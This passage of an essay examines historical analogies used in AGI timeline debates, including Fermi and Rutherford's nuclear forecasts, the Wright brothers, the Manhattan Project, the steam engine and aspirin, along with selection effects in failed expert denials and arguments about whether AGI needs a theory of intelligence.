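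Yudkowsky says that in the same exchange Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The probability is the same, but this wording makes Fermi's doubt sound like a denial. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said a year later that net power from fission, if possible, was fifty years away, but he admits he did not keep the citation.

One commenter agreed that learning about the ten percent changed how they saw the story. Another objected that a forecast worded so badly that it misleads the listener is hardly better in practice than a wrong one. If experts who privately give AGI a ten percent chance call it "remote", the public cannot learn the truth by listening to them. Aird answered that people can ask for a number, as Rabi did. Asking helps when the wording is poor, but not when the expert's own probability is badly wrong.

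A stronger objection in the comments is that Fermi must have lacked most of the information he needed, since even at ten percent he thought a chain reaction more likely to be impossible than possible. He did lack it, because nobody had yet measured whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Herbert Anderson, his partner at Columbia, later wrote that nothing known at the time guaranteed that it would.

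Yudkowsky and Soares take a harsher view in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. Fermi's first response to Szilard's idea was "Nuts!", and they ask what physical argument could have justified it. They suspect the idea just felt crazy. They reject a defence they have heard from others, that the Earth would already have exploded if such reactions were possible. They say people can always find an equally plausible argument against something true, and that engineers can deliberately arrange atoms to split. Rutherford had used much the same argument to reassure Smithells, so at least one great physicist of the period took it seriously.

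Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Fermi's "Nuts!" was too strong. But he had good reason to doubt that a chain reaction would work, because a relevant quantity had not been measured, and he set up an experiment to measure it. He and Szilard disagreed largely about what to do in the meantime. Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that a chain reaction would work and take precautions. Both attitudes are compatible with a probability of ten percent. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that ten percent is not remote, not that every remote danger deserves attention.

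### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The evidence for Wright's prediction is a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he recalled what he had told his brother seven years before. Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the story to make the achievement sound more remarkable, that his memory may have changed, or that he may have spoken in frustration without meaning it as an estimate. Even if the prediction was sincere, he made it once, in private, during years of work on the problem, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish.

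A commenter complained that this was speculation and that Aird had no evidence against the story. That is true, but an inventor's own recollection is not strong evidence for it either. The number also varies. Yudkowsky gave fifty years in 2017, and he and Soares gave a thousand in 2025.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a failed forecast that was printed at the time. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, reasoning from how long birds might have needed to evolve wings. The Wrights flew two months and eight days later. The date and wording are certain, but the forecaster was a newspaper, so the example shows little about experts. Ord says that a "staggering list" of eminent scientists also thought flight impossible or decades away. Aird checked two quotations from such a list. One appeared to be genuine, but Aird found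 the other only on pages that gave no source.

### What four chosen cases can show

Aird counts a fourth case, the surprise of the bomb itself. Yudkowsky notes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird answers that wartime secrecy explains much of this. Even Harry Truman did not learn of the bomb project until he became president. Aird adds that AI research was far more open in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that what matters is how open AI research will be when the crucial advances happen, and he expected it to be closed by then.

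Suppose that all four cases are clear failures. How much they show about experts still depends on how people found them. Bayes' rule says how far evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the first hypothesis ÷ its chance under the second)

One hypothesis might be that confident expert denials are wrong 50 percent of the time, and another that they are wrong 1 percent of the time. If somebody drew four denials at random, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16, under the first hypothesis and 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million, under the second. Finding all four wrong would therefore multiply the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 6.25 million, enough to convince almost anyone.

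But if somebody searched 1,000 denials for failures, they should find about ten even if experts are wrong only 1 percent of the time, and the chance of finding at least four would be 99 percent. If experts are wrong half the time, that chance is practically 100 percent. Finding at least four failures therefore shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.01, so a person who began 50 percent confident that experts are wrong half the time would end at about 50.3 percent. Aird makes this argument in a footnote, using error rates of 1 and 99 percent. The table shows how the result depends on the number of denials searched, assuming that they are independent and that the searcher finds every failure.

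| How the four failures were found | Chance if experts err 1% of the time | Chance if experts err 50% of the time | Shift in the odds towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random draws, all failures | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 16 | 6.25 million |
| Search of 100 denials | 1.8% | almost 100% | 54 |
| Search of 300 denials | 35% | almost 100% | 2.8 |
| Search of 1,000 denials | 99% | almost 100% | 1.01 |

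Kokotajlo's best reply to Aird is that chosen examples can still be informative if the pool they came from is small. If a list of the hundred most important technologies includes nuclear weapons and aircraft, then at least 2 percent of them surprised nearly everyone. This is a strong reply because AGI would belong on the same list. But 2 percent is a low minimum, and the four cases are less independent than the table implies, since three of them concern atomic energy.

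Another commenter defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. Someone who has no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a great deal by weighing one from the packet. Aird agreed. The example works, though, because the jelly baby is picked at random, and weighing the heaviest one anyone could find would reveal much less about the rest.

Another comment criticised Aird's method, arguing that almost any failed prediction has some flaw that could excuse it, such as vague wording or a doubtful source, and that the flaws in these cases may be no worse than those of the average twentieth-century expert prediction. Aird accepted that this criticism had some merit. Considering only failures lets an advocate find plenty of them and lets a critic explain each one away.

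### Why "not safely far off" does not mean "near"

These criticisms don't refute the modest conclusion that an expert's denial is no guarantee, because one clear failure is enough to show it. The physicists of 1939 who thought the bomb would have to wait for the next generation are a better example than any of the famous quotations.

Anyone arguing that AGI is probably near would need to show how often a technology arrives soon after experts call it distant. The stories show only that experts called some technologies distant before they arrived. Suppose experts say 1,000 technologies are decades away, and 20 of them arrive within five years. A historian who studied only those 20 would find a failed denial every time, even though the experts were right about the other 980.

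Yudkowsky's own explanation leads to the same result. If experts cannot tell a distant technology from a close one, their denials are poor evidence in both directions. Suppose they answer "decades" 95 percent of the time when a technology is decades away, and 90 percent of the time when it is two years away. Someone who gave the two-year possibility a 10 percent chance should lower that estimate only to about 9.5 percent after hearing "decades". Ignoring the experts would leave it at 10 percent, and nothing in the argument would raise it. Yudkowsky accepts this, and notes that people were also saying "fifty years" about AGI sixty years ago.

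Many people also expected too much of nuclear energy too early. Badash and colleagues describe four decades of such hopes and fears. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. In 1903 Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator. The press claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. These people were right that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, but anyone who concluded in 1903 that atomic bombs were near would have been about forty years too early. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) recognises that people have erred in both directions, putting flight and nuclear weapons fifty years away when they were two years away, or saying decades too early that they would come shortly.

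Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from AI itself that forecasts about AI have been too late. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. These examples are also selected, and a good forecaster who gives many events a 2.3 percent chance will see some of them happen. But repeated errors in the same direction would be a reason to expect AGI sooner, while a list of failed denials about other technologies is not.

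## The view that the comparison fails because intelligence has no theory

Some critics reject the bomb comparison regardless of what Rutherford and Fermi meant. They argue that physicists built the bomb quickly because they understood fission, and that nobody understands intelligence in the same way. If they are right, how long the bomb took is no guide to how long AGI will take. Some of these critics also conclude that AGI is a long way off.

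### A project that began with the principles

In 2019 Martin and Halina responded to repeated calls for a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that the original project repaid its funding because it started from principles that physicists already understood. Nobody has such principles for intelligence, in animals or in machines. Scientists know a fair amount about the neural mechanisms behind sophisticated behaviour, but they cannot explain how animals learn and reason so flexibly. Martin and Halina therefore think a crash programme for AGI would be a much riskier investment than the Manhattan Project was.

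The bomb's builders also had a well-defined problem. They knew that packing enough of a certain kind of atom into a small enough space would cause an explosion, and they had to work out how to do it. Martin and Halina think AGI research has no such central problem and no agreement on how to recognise success. They point to research on animal minds, where scientists dispute both what counts as general intelligence and how to test for it. Beating the best human at one task is a clear goal, but pursuing many separate goals of that kind is not a single project like building the bomb.

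Proponents of this view exaggerate how complete the science of nuclear weapons was, but the physicists of 1942 did know which constants to measure and how each one would change their estimates. AI researchers have no equivalent list of measurements from which they could estimate how much work is left, so the contrast between the two cases is still valid.

Martin and Halina also argue that the bomb project differed from AI research because it gathered many of the world's experts into one military effort, had unprecedented funding, and was driven by fear of a German bomb. The funding point is now the weakest of these. They put the project's cost at about $30 billion in today's money and found no AI programme close to that, but by 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues were describing several corporate efforts as AI Manhattan Projects. Still, money alone doesn't answer their main objection.

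### A rocket with an unknown distance to travel

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), prefers to compare AI with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and rockets. They knew why a rocket went up, what would happen if they made it 25 percent bigger, and how far it had to go. Evans suggests that Isaac Newton could, in principle, have done the maths for the Saturn rocket.

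A standard formula shows what such a theory provides:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

A spacecraft in low orbit has to gain about 3.1 kilometres per second to reach the moon. The exhaust of an Apollo-era hydrogen-burning engine left at about 4.1 kilometres per second. The spacecraft's starting mass must therefore be about 2.1 times its final mass, so slightly more than half of the starting mass has to be propellant. An engineer could work this out before building anything.

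Nobody can do the same for AGI. Evans says that researchers have no coherent model of what general intelligence is, or of why people have more of it than dogs. They also don't know why large language models (systems trained to predict text) work so well, or how much better they can get. They can see progress, but they don't know how far they are from AGI. Extending the trend can't predict when AGI will arrive if nobody can say where on the chart human intelligence belongs.

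Evans concludes that expert forecasts of AGI are intuitions, and that averaging them in a survey does not create certainty. This is mostly right. Averaging can cancel errors in different directions, but not an error that most of the experts share, and experts who all lack a theory of intelligence could easily share one.

Disputes about measurement support this view. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes a split between researchers who want AI to perform well across many tasks and those who want to model intelligence itself. It argues that benchmarks resembling intelligence tests assume they measure a stable quantity, though the evidence suggests they don't.

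AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, a newsletter essay from 2025, calls nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI because AGI has no test as unmistakable as an explosion. It gives the example of o3, a model OpenAI released that year, which the economist Tyler Cowen thought was AGI and others saw as a marginal improvement. The essay sorts definitions of AGI by whether they concern a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its test results. Effects depend on how people adopt the system and can take decades to appear. Inner workings are hard to observe, and developers can build systems that beat a test without being very useful.

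Evans doubts that anyone can measure the distance to AGI. AI Snake Oil goes further and denies that any particular level of capability marks AGI's arrival. If this is right, forecasters should instead predict specific abilities or economic effects. Those could still come early or late, so the essay's argument about definitions does not by itself favour long timelines.

### The first-step fallacy

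Even a large, measurable improvement may not be progress towards AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the assumption that all AI research moves along one continuous path to general intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

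In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) applies the criticism to more recent systems. People had described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards more general AI. Mitchell argues that a task's difficulty for people is a poor measure of a machine's progress. Chess is hard for people but relatively easy for computers, while perception and movement, which a one-year-old manages without effort, have proved much harder to automate.

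A system can also reach the right answers for the wrong reasons. Machine-learning systems often pick up "shortcuts", statistical patterns that happen to give correct answers in the training data but fail elsewhere. Descriptive names can hide this problem. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers for calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell has the same worry about tests with names like "reading comprehension", since a machine can beat the average human score without reading as well as a human does.

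The physicist David Deutsch takes the most extreme position. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, includes the claim that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI."

Achievements can be evidence of progress toward AGI even without a theory of intelligence. An achievement is evidence that a method leads to AGI if methods that lead there are more likely to produce it than methods that don't. A chess program could be expected to win eventually whether or not its method led to AGI, so Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was very weak evidence. It would be more surprising for a dead-end method to learn law, programming and mathematics without a separate design for each. Systems may succeed by using shortcuts, which weakens this evidence but does not eliminate it. Without a theory of intelligence, critics also cannot show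 that a particular method is a dead end. Mitchell acknowledged in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether larger networks and more data would be enough.

### Six unsolved problems

Unlike the critics so far, who say that nobody can list what is missing, Bouchard (2025) lists six problems that she argues researchers must solve before reaching AGI. Her Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, defines AGI as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems like a human, at a human level of competence.

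| Problem | What an AI system would have to do |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | Break tasks into smaller ones, as "make a sandwich" includes "get some bread" |
| Continual learning | Keep learning after its developers have released it |
| Learning from video | Predict what will happen in a scene without predicting every pixel |
| Data efficiency | Learn a concept from a few examples, as people often do |
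| Generalisation | Cope with situations unlike those in its training data |
| Reliability | Match human accuracy, which on some tasks may be 99.999 percent |

Her best example is AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar could not learn the game by trial and error from scratch, so it began by imitating 971,000 human games. At ten minutes each, those games would take 18.5 years to play without a break. It then needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach Grandmaster level, at least a thousand times what any professional could fit into a lifetime.

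Reliability matters because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Bouchard quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that if language models turned out to be an economic disappointment, reliability would be the most likely reason, though he did not expect them to disappoint.

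Bouchard claims that language models have made "no progress" on any of the six problems, and two commenters challenged her. One pointed out that o3 had reached human-level scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a new rule from a few examples. That seems to be at least some progress on generalisation and data efficiency. The other offered to bet that judges would find videos from a 2025 model more realistic than those from a 2023 model. Winning the bet would not strictly refute her, since she was writing about language models and a realistic video doesn't prove that the system understands the scene. But progress by any kind of AI system would matter to a timeline.

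Her list is also in some tension with Martin and Halina's argument. If these six problems are all that is missing, AI has something close to a roadmap, and a well-funded programme could assign a team to each. But to be a roadmap in Levin and Maas's sense, the list would have to be complete and have a clear test for when each problem is solved. Bouchard doesn't establish that it meets either condition, and she doubts that anyone can readily measure progress on the problems.

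### The argument in steps

The objection to the bomb comparison comes down to this:

1. The time one technology took is a guide to the time another will take only if both start from similar knowledge of the principle and of the remaining problems.
2. When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, physicists knew the principle of the bomb and had a list of remaining problems.
3. AI researchers have neither for AGI.
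4. So the three years from 1942 to 1945 are no guide to how long AGI will take.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is true as long as "knew the principle" does not require knowing the quantities accurately. The third is the most open to dispute, because some researchers think we already know the principle, which is to train on enough data with enough computing power.

A critic who concludes that AGI is far off needs a premise that none of the four steps supports, for example that the missing science will take decades.

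### Starting the comparison in 1933

A defender of the analogy can reply that Martin and Halina chose a year that suits their argument. In 1933 nobody knew how to release nuclear energy on a useful scale either, yet the bomb was only twelve years away. Levin and Maas note that some observers have compared AI research to the nuclear physics of the 1930s, not to that of 1942. Evans quotes P. G. Wodehouse's 1934 comic novel *Right Ho, Jeeves*, whose narrator has read about people trying to split the atom without the foggiest idea of what will happen if they do.

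Anyone who moves the starting date back to 1933, however, has to give up the three-year interval and the hope that a crash programme would have helped. The twelve-year interval is no more dependable, because it includes the five-year wait for fission, which could easily have been shorter or longer.

Critics can also answer that Szilard, in 1933, had a finite list of elements to test and knew what a positive result would look like, even though he had no guarantee that any of them would work. Nobody today has a comparable list of candidates for whatever AGI still lacks.

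The defender is right, though, that a field can go from no workable mechanism to a device in little more than a decade, so the absence of a theory today does not rule out rapid progress later.

### What the brain proves

Another reply is that evolution produced the human brain without any theory of intelligence, so at least one route to general intelligence exists.

Most of the critics accept that AGI is physically possible. Evans knows of no law of physics that forbids it. Deutsch goes further, arguing in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. But he adds that nobody is close to knowing how brains achieve their abilities.

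Some people have tried to get a more useful number from the brain by estimating its computing power. Mitchell cites a 2020 report's estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would more likely than not be enough to match human performance, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". Critics object that having enough computing power doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive if nobody knows what software to run.

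Mitchell also doubts that the brain alone is the right example. She cites research suggesting that thinking depends heavily on the body, because the neural structures for thought are extensively linked to those for sensing and movement. Emotions and social life may be essential too. If so, the existence proof is a whole person living among other people, and researchers know even less about which parts they need to reproduce. This is a good reason not to assume that AGI will arrive once computers match the brain's computing power. It doesn't make AGI impossible, because bodies are physical systems too, and a machine might achieve similar abilities in a different way.

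### Whether ignorance supports a late date

If nobody knows how AGI would work, nobody knows that it is far away either. Evans accepts this, and Bouchard accepts part of it. She says that nobody can tell whether AGI is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years off, and she rejects any extrapolation that lacks an explanatory theory, including the inference that AGI is centuries away because progress on her six problems is slow. Yet she considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years, and in a later comment she put the chance in the next decade at "much less than 0.01%", largely for the reasons in her essay.

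Justifying a probability below 1 in 10,000 requires a lot of knowledge about the six problems. Suppose AGI needs solutions to all of them, and each has the same chance of being solved within ten years. The chance of solving all six depends on whether those chances are independent, meaning that solving one problem makes solving the others no more likely.

| Chance of solving each problem | Chance of solving all six, if independent | Chance of solving all six, if one idea solves them all |
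|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% | 20% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 80% | 26% | 80% |

Her figure is reasonable only in the top row, and only if the problems are close to independent. Her essay suggests that they are not, since she links AlphaStar's need for large amounts of data to its difficulty with planning and says that better video prediction might help a system form concepts. AlphaStar also became a Grandmaster without solving data efficiency, so an unsolved problem does not always prevent the result. A person could still think AGI unlikely within a decade, but a probability this low needs much stronger evidence than a list of open problems.

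Critics who favour a late date can instead cite failed AI predictions. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Evans reports that in 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Both were badly wrong. These failures are a reason to distrust confident early dates, but they are selected examples, as are the failed denials of flight and atomic energy. They are also evidence about forecasters, not about how long the missing science will take.

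Deutsch's 2012 essay shows that lacking a theory of intelligence does little to settle how far away AGI is. He wrote that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades, but he also found it plausible that researchers were a single idea away from the breakthrough. He reasoned that the information behind general intelligence must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, since humans have general intelligence and apes do not. This is weak evidence that the idea is simple, because that difference modifies a chimpanzee's brain, which nobody knows how to program either. Still, his two claims are consistent, because one discovery might supply a theory that is entirely missing.

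The critics are therefore right that nobody should predict AGI's arrival by adding three, seven or twelve years from the history of the bomb to the present date. For the same reason, a sceptic cannot use the slow development of some other technology to show that AGI is many decades away. Evans applies his doubts in both directions, and answers "Maybe, yes!" when he uses his own analogy to ask whether ever-larger models will reach the moon.

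## The view that working devices often come before the theory

Some people accept that nobody has a theory of intelligence but deny that anyone needs one to build AGI. They point out that inventions have often worked long before scientists could explain them, usually citing the steam engine, the aeroplane and various drugs. If AGI is like these, the lack of a theory is no reason to think it is far away. But then the atomic bomb is the wrong precedent, because its builders had a theory.

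### The steam engine

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a spray of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The air outside then pushed the piston down, and the piston pulled on the pump through a rocking beam.

Newcomen's engine relied on some established physics. Experiments with barometers in the 1640s had shown that air has weight, and in 1690 the French inventor Denis Papin had described using condensing steam to move a piston. Nobody knows whether Newcomen had read Papin. But anyone who understood air pressure could calculate how hard the engine would pull. The Dudley piston was about 53 centimetres across, so the atmosphere could press on it with at most about 2.3 tonnes of force.

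What nobody knew was how much work a given amount of heat could do. Early engines turned less than 1 percent of the coal's heat into work, and their builders could not tell whether that was close to the limit. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824, 112 years after the Dudley engine, that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which an engine runs. In modern form, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero:

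maximum efficiency = 1 − (condenser temperature ÷ boiler temperature)

For steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 20°C (293 kelvin), the limit on efficiency is 21 percent, more than twenty times what the early engines achieved. Carnot reached this result while wrongly believing that heat was an indestructible fluid. An engineer in 1712 could have predicted that a steam pump would work, but not how good steam engines would become.

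### The Wright brothers' measurements

Orville and Wilbur Wright flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, four years after Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for information about flight. Their 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they expected. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan, and tested up to 200 small wings on balances made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. They were working with a standard formula:

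lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for air. Engineers had put *k* at 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour) since the 1750s. The Wrights found it was about 0.0033, which is close to the modern value. Their 1903 aircraft had about 510 square feet of wing. At 30 miles per hour, with a coefficient of 0.5, their constant gives 757 pounds of lift, roughly the weight of the aircraft and its pilot. The old constant gives 1,148 pounds, so anyone who relied on it would have built an aircraft too heavy to fly at that speed.

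In 1902 the Wright brothers made hundreds of glides to learn how to balance and steer. They also calculated that they needed an engine of at least 8 horsepower, and their mechanic built one that produced 12.

The Wrights had no theory that could predict lift from the shape of a wing. The best-known attempt, a formula based on Newton's mechanics, underestimates the lift of a wing tilted at 5 degrees by a factor of more than twenty, and an inventor who trusted it would have given up. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia worked out the modern explanation between 1902 and 1906. They related lift to the circulation of air around the wing, a measure of how much faster the air moves over the top than underneath. Ludwig Prandtl extended the theory to wings of realistic length in 1918. The theory came only slightly later than the aeroplane, but the Wrights did not use it.

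Frisch and Peierls understood how a bomb would work but got its critical mass badly wrong. The Wrights had accurate numbers they could not explain, and those were enough for a first flight.

### Aspirin

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971. Its history began with willow bark, which contains a related chemical. In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported giving the powdered bark to about fifty people with fevers. The bark helped, though he had tried it partly because he mistakenly believed that remedies grow near the causes of disease, and willows grow in the damp ground where fevers were common.

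By 1899 Bayer's chemists knew aspirin's chemical structure and how to make it in pure form. Doctors knew that drugs of this family lowered fevers, eased pain and upset the stomach, but they did not know what aspirin acted on in the body. The British pharmacologist John Vane later explained both the benefits and the main side effect when he found that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to pain and fever and also protect the stomach lining.

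People found new uses for such drugs, and new drugs like them, before Vane explained how they worked. In 1950 Lawrence Craven, a Californian doctor, proposed aspirin for preventing heart attacks after noticing that it made patients bleed more easily. The British company Boots found ibuprofen by testing hundreds of compounds on animals, and put it on sale in 1969. Once the mechanism was known, companies could design painkillers to be gentler on the stomach. Merck launched one of these, Vioxx, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Knowing the mechanism had given researchers a better idea of where to look, but they still had to test the drug on people.

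### From birds to brains

The best-developed version of this view for AI comes from Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He imagines a debate in the late 1800s between "Shorty", who thinks flying machines will arrive soon after engines become powerful enough for their weight, and "Longs", who objects that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing. Longs sounds sensible, and many arguments against early AGI have the same form. His reasoning can be set out in six steps:

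1. Birds showed that flight was possible, though much about how they fly was still unexplained in 1903.
2. People first flew at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight.
3. So the unexplained features of birds did not delay flight for long. Aircraft did not need some of them, such as flapping, and inventors soon managed others, such as steering.
4. Evolution produces complicated and efficient organs even where a simple, wasteful design would do. The brain would therefore look just as mysterious if transformative AI were easy to build.
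5. In AI, the size of a neural network and the length of its training play the part that engine power played in flight.
6. So transformative AI may follow within a few years of the computing power needed to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

Kokotajlo is confident about the fourth step. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, so evolution favored clever tricks that an engineer could skip. He concludes that the brain's complexity is "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI will be difficult. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance of finding the brain simple if transformative AI is easy, and a 1 percent chance if it is hard. Finding that the brain is complicated then multiplies the odds that transformative AI is easy by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, which reduces them by only about 4 percent.

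Some evidence also supports the second step. Kokotajlo guessed that power for weight was the key variable before looking up the Wrights' engine, and a research assistant then collected data on other engines. Many of the steam figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, and the bird muscle figure comes from one species, but Kokotajlo doubts that better data would change the overall pattern.

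He goes further and says that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not in which decade. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's enormous steam-powered machine briefly lifted off its track near London, but he had no good way to control it. In 1903 Samuel Langley's aircraft crashed twice, although its engine produced nearly four times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine. *Brains planes blimps and algorithms*, a forum post about the same history, emphasises the brothers' study of birds, their models of lift and their wind tunnel. Powerful engines were clearly not sufficient, but the Wrights solved the remaining problems in about four years, as Shorty would have expected.

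The fifth step is the weakest. Engineers could work out in advance that power relative to weight mattered to flight, because an aircraft has to lift its own engine, and they could calculate how much power a given design needed. Nobody can calculate how large a network must be, or how long it must train, to produce transformative AI. Kokotajlo says in a footnote that he has not explained why size and training time should be the key variables. He does argue that increasing them makes the remaining design problem easier, just as a much stronger engine would make crude aircraft possible. His example is a U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity, but he later acknowledged that the low centre of gravity would not keep it stable. The craft would therefore have needed a solution to the control problem, however strong its engine was.

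The analogy with flight may also make intelligence look easier to build than it is. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows. This is some reason to expect fewer routes to intelligence than to flight.

Kokotajlo calls the history of flight only weak evidence for the sixth step. His argument is more useful as a test for critics. Anyone who says that AI lacks some ability of the brain should show that transformative AI needs it, and that researchers will not find it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument about learning from few examples, one of Bouchard's six problems. The argument is that jobs such as managing a corporation provide too little data for a slow learner, that researchers have failed for decades to make AI learn as efficiently as people,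 and that larger networks improve too gradually to close the gap. He was not convinced, partly because he had not checked these claims, but the argument meets both requirements.

### The alchemy dispute

AI researchers argued publicly about theory and practice in December 2017 at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, was accepting a test-of-time award with Ben Recht for a paper they had written together. In his speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers were using techniques they did not understand. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying "Alchemy worked", since alchemists had developed metallurgy, dyes, medicines and glass, although they had also tried to turn base metals into gold.

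Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, responded the next day (Synced, 2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that devices have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and named the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple problems and take up complicated ones only once they matter in practice. He said that criticising AI researchers for lacking a theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot.

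LeCun's best evidence came from the history of neural networks. Training a network means adjusting it to reduce its errors, which is like walking downhill in search of the lowest point. Mathematicians can prove that this search will succeed for some simpler methods, which have a single valley, but they had no such guarantee for neural networks, which have many. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although they already worked well in many situations. This shows that insisting on a theory can lead researchers to abandon methods that work. Because the example comes from AI itself, it does not depend on any resemblance between AI and steam engines.

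His historical list is less convincing. It contains only successes, and some of them relied on more science than he implies. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reports an objection from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning. Gilbert argues that engineering of this kind was historically built on natural science, while deep learning (the use of large neural networks) grew out of a metaphor about neurons in the brain. His claim about engineering fits Newcomen's use of air pressure but not the use of willow bark.

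In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi described the problem as one of teaching, and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could follow. He was not asking anyone to wait for a theory. He and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by "rigor" they mainly meant better experiments. They wanted researchers to run controlled tests, as physicists do, and not just try things until a benchmark score went up. They didn't want innovation to slow down. The Wrights' wind tunnel was the kind of work they were asking for, so LeCun's aeroplane example supports Rahimi's position at least as well as LeCun's.

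*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the dispute, compares alchemy with cryptography before the theoretical work of Claude Shannon and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. Trial and error works poorly when failure is invisible. A bad steam pump visibly fails to move water, but a broken cipher can seem secure for years while an enemy reads the messages.

Researchers developed large language models after the dispute, without a complete theory of deep learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in 2026, argues that pieces of such a theory are now emerging. LeCun was therefore right that AI could make a great deal of progress before the theory was worked out.

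### Mokyr's case for knowing why

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, calls the knowledge of nature behind a technique its "epistemic base". The smallest possible base is knowing that the technique works. Mokyr accepts that people have invented some techniques by accident or trial and error with only this base. He also accepts that the base can be false. People drained swamps to prevent malaria because they thought bad air caused the disease, and draining the swamps helped.

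Mokyr argues that a narrow base of knowledge limits later progress. Inventors who know why something works can adjust it intelligently and avoid spending years on things that cannot work. Without that knowledge, improvements tend to become smaller and may stop. Mokyr uses this to explain why many brilliant inventions before 1750 produced so little lasting economic growth, in what he calls a world of "iron-making without metallurgy" and "farming without soil science". Econlib gives the spinning jenny as an example of an invention that came from mechanical tinkering rather than broader scientific principles. Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The Irish Examiner's *Nobel economics prize goes to trio for innovation-driven economic growth studies* (2025) reported that the committee credited him with showing that innovations keep following one another only if people also have scientific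 explanations for them.

The steam engine only partly fits this view. The best Newcomen engines of the 1770s turned about 1 percent of the coal's heat into work. By the 1830s the best engines in Cornwall managed about 8 percent, although hardly any engineers had read Carnot. Watt made one of the largest improvements in 1765. He noticed that spraying water into the cylinder cooled it on every stroke, so the next steam had to reheat it, and he moved the condensation to a separate chamber. Cornish engineers later published monthly figures for their engines, which let them see whose changes saved coal.

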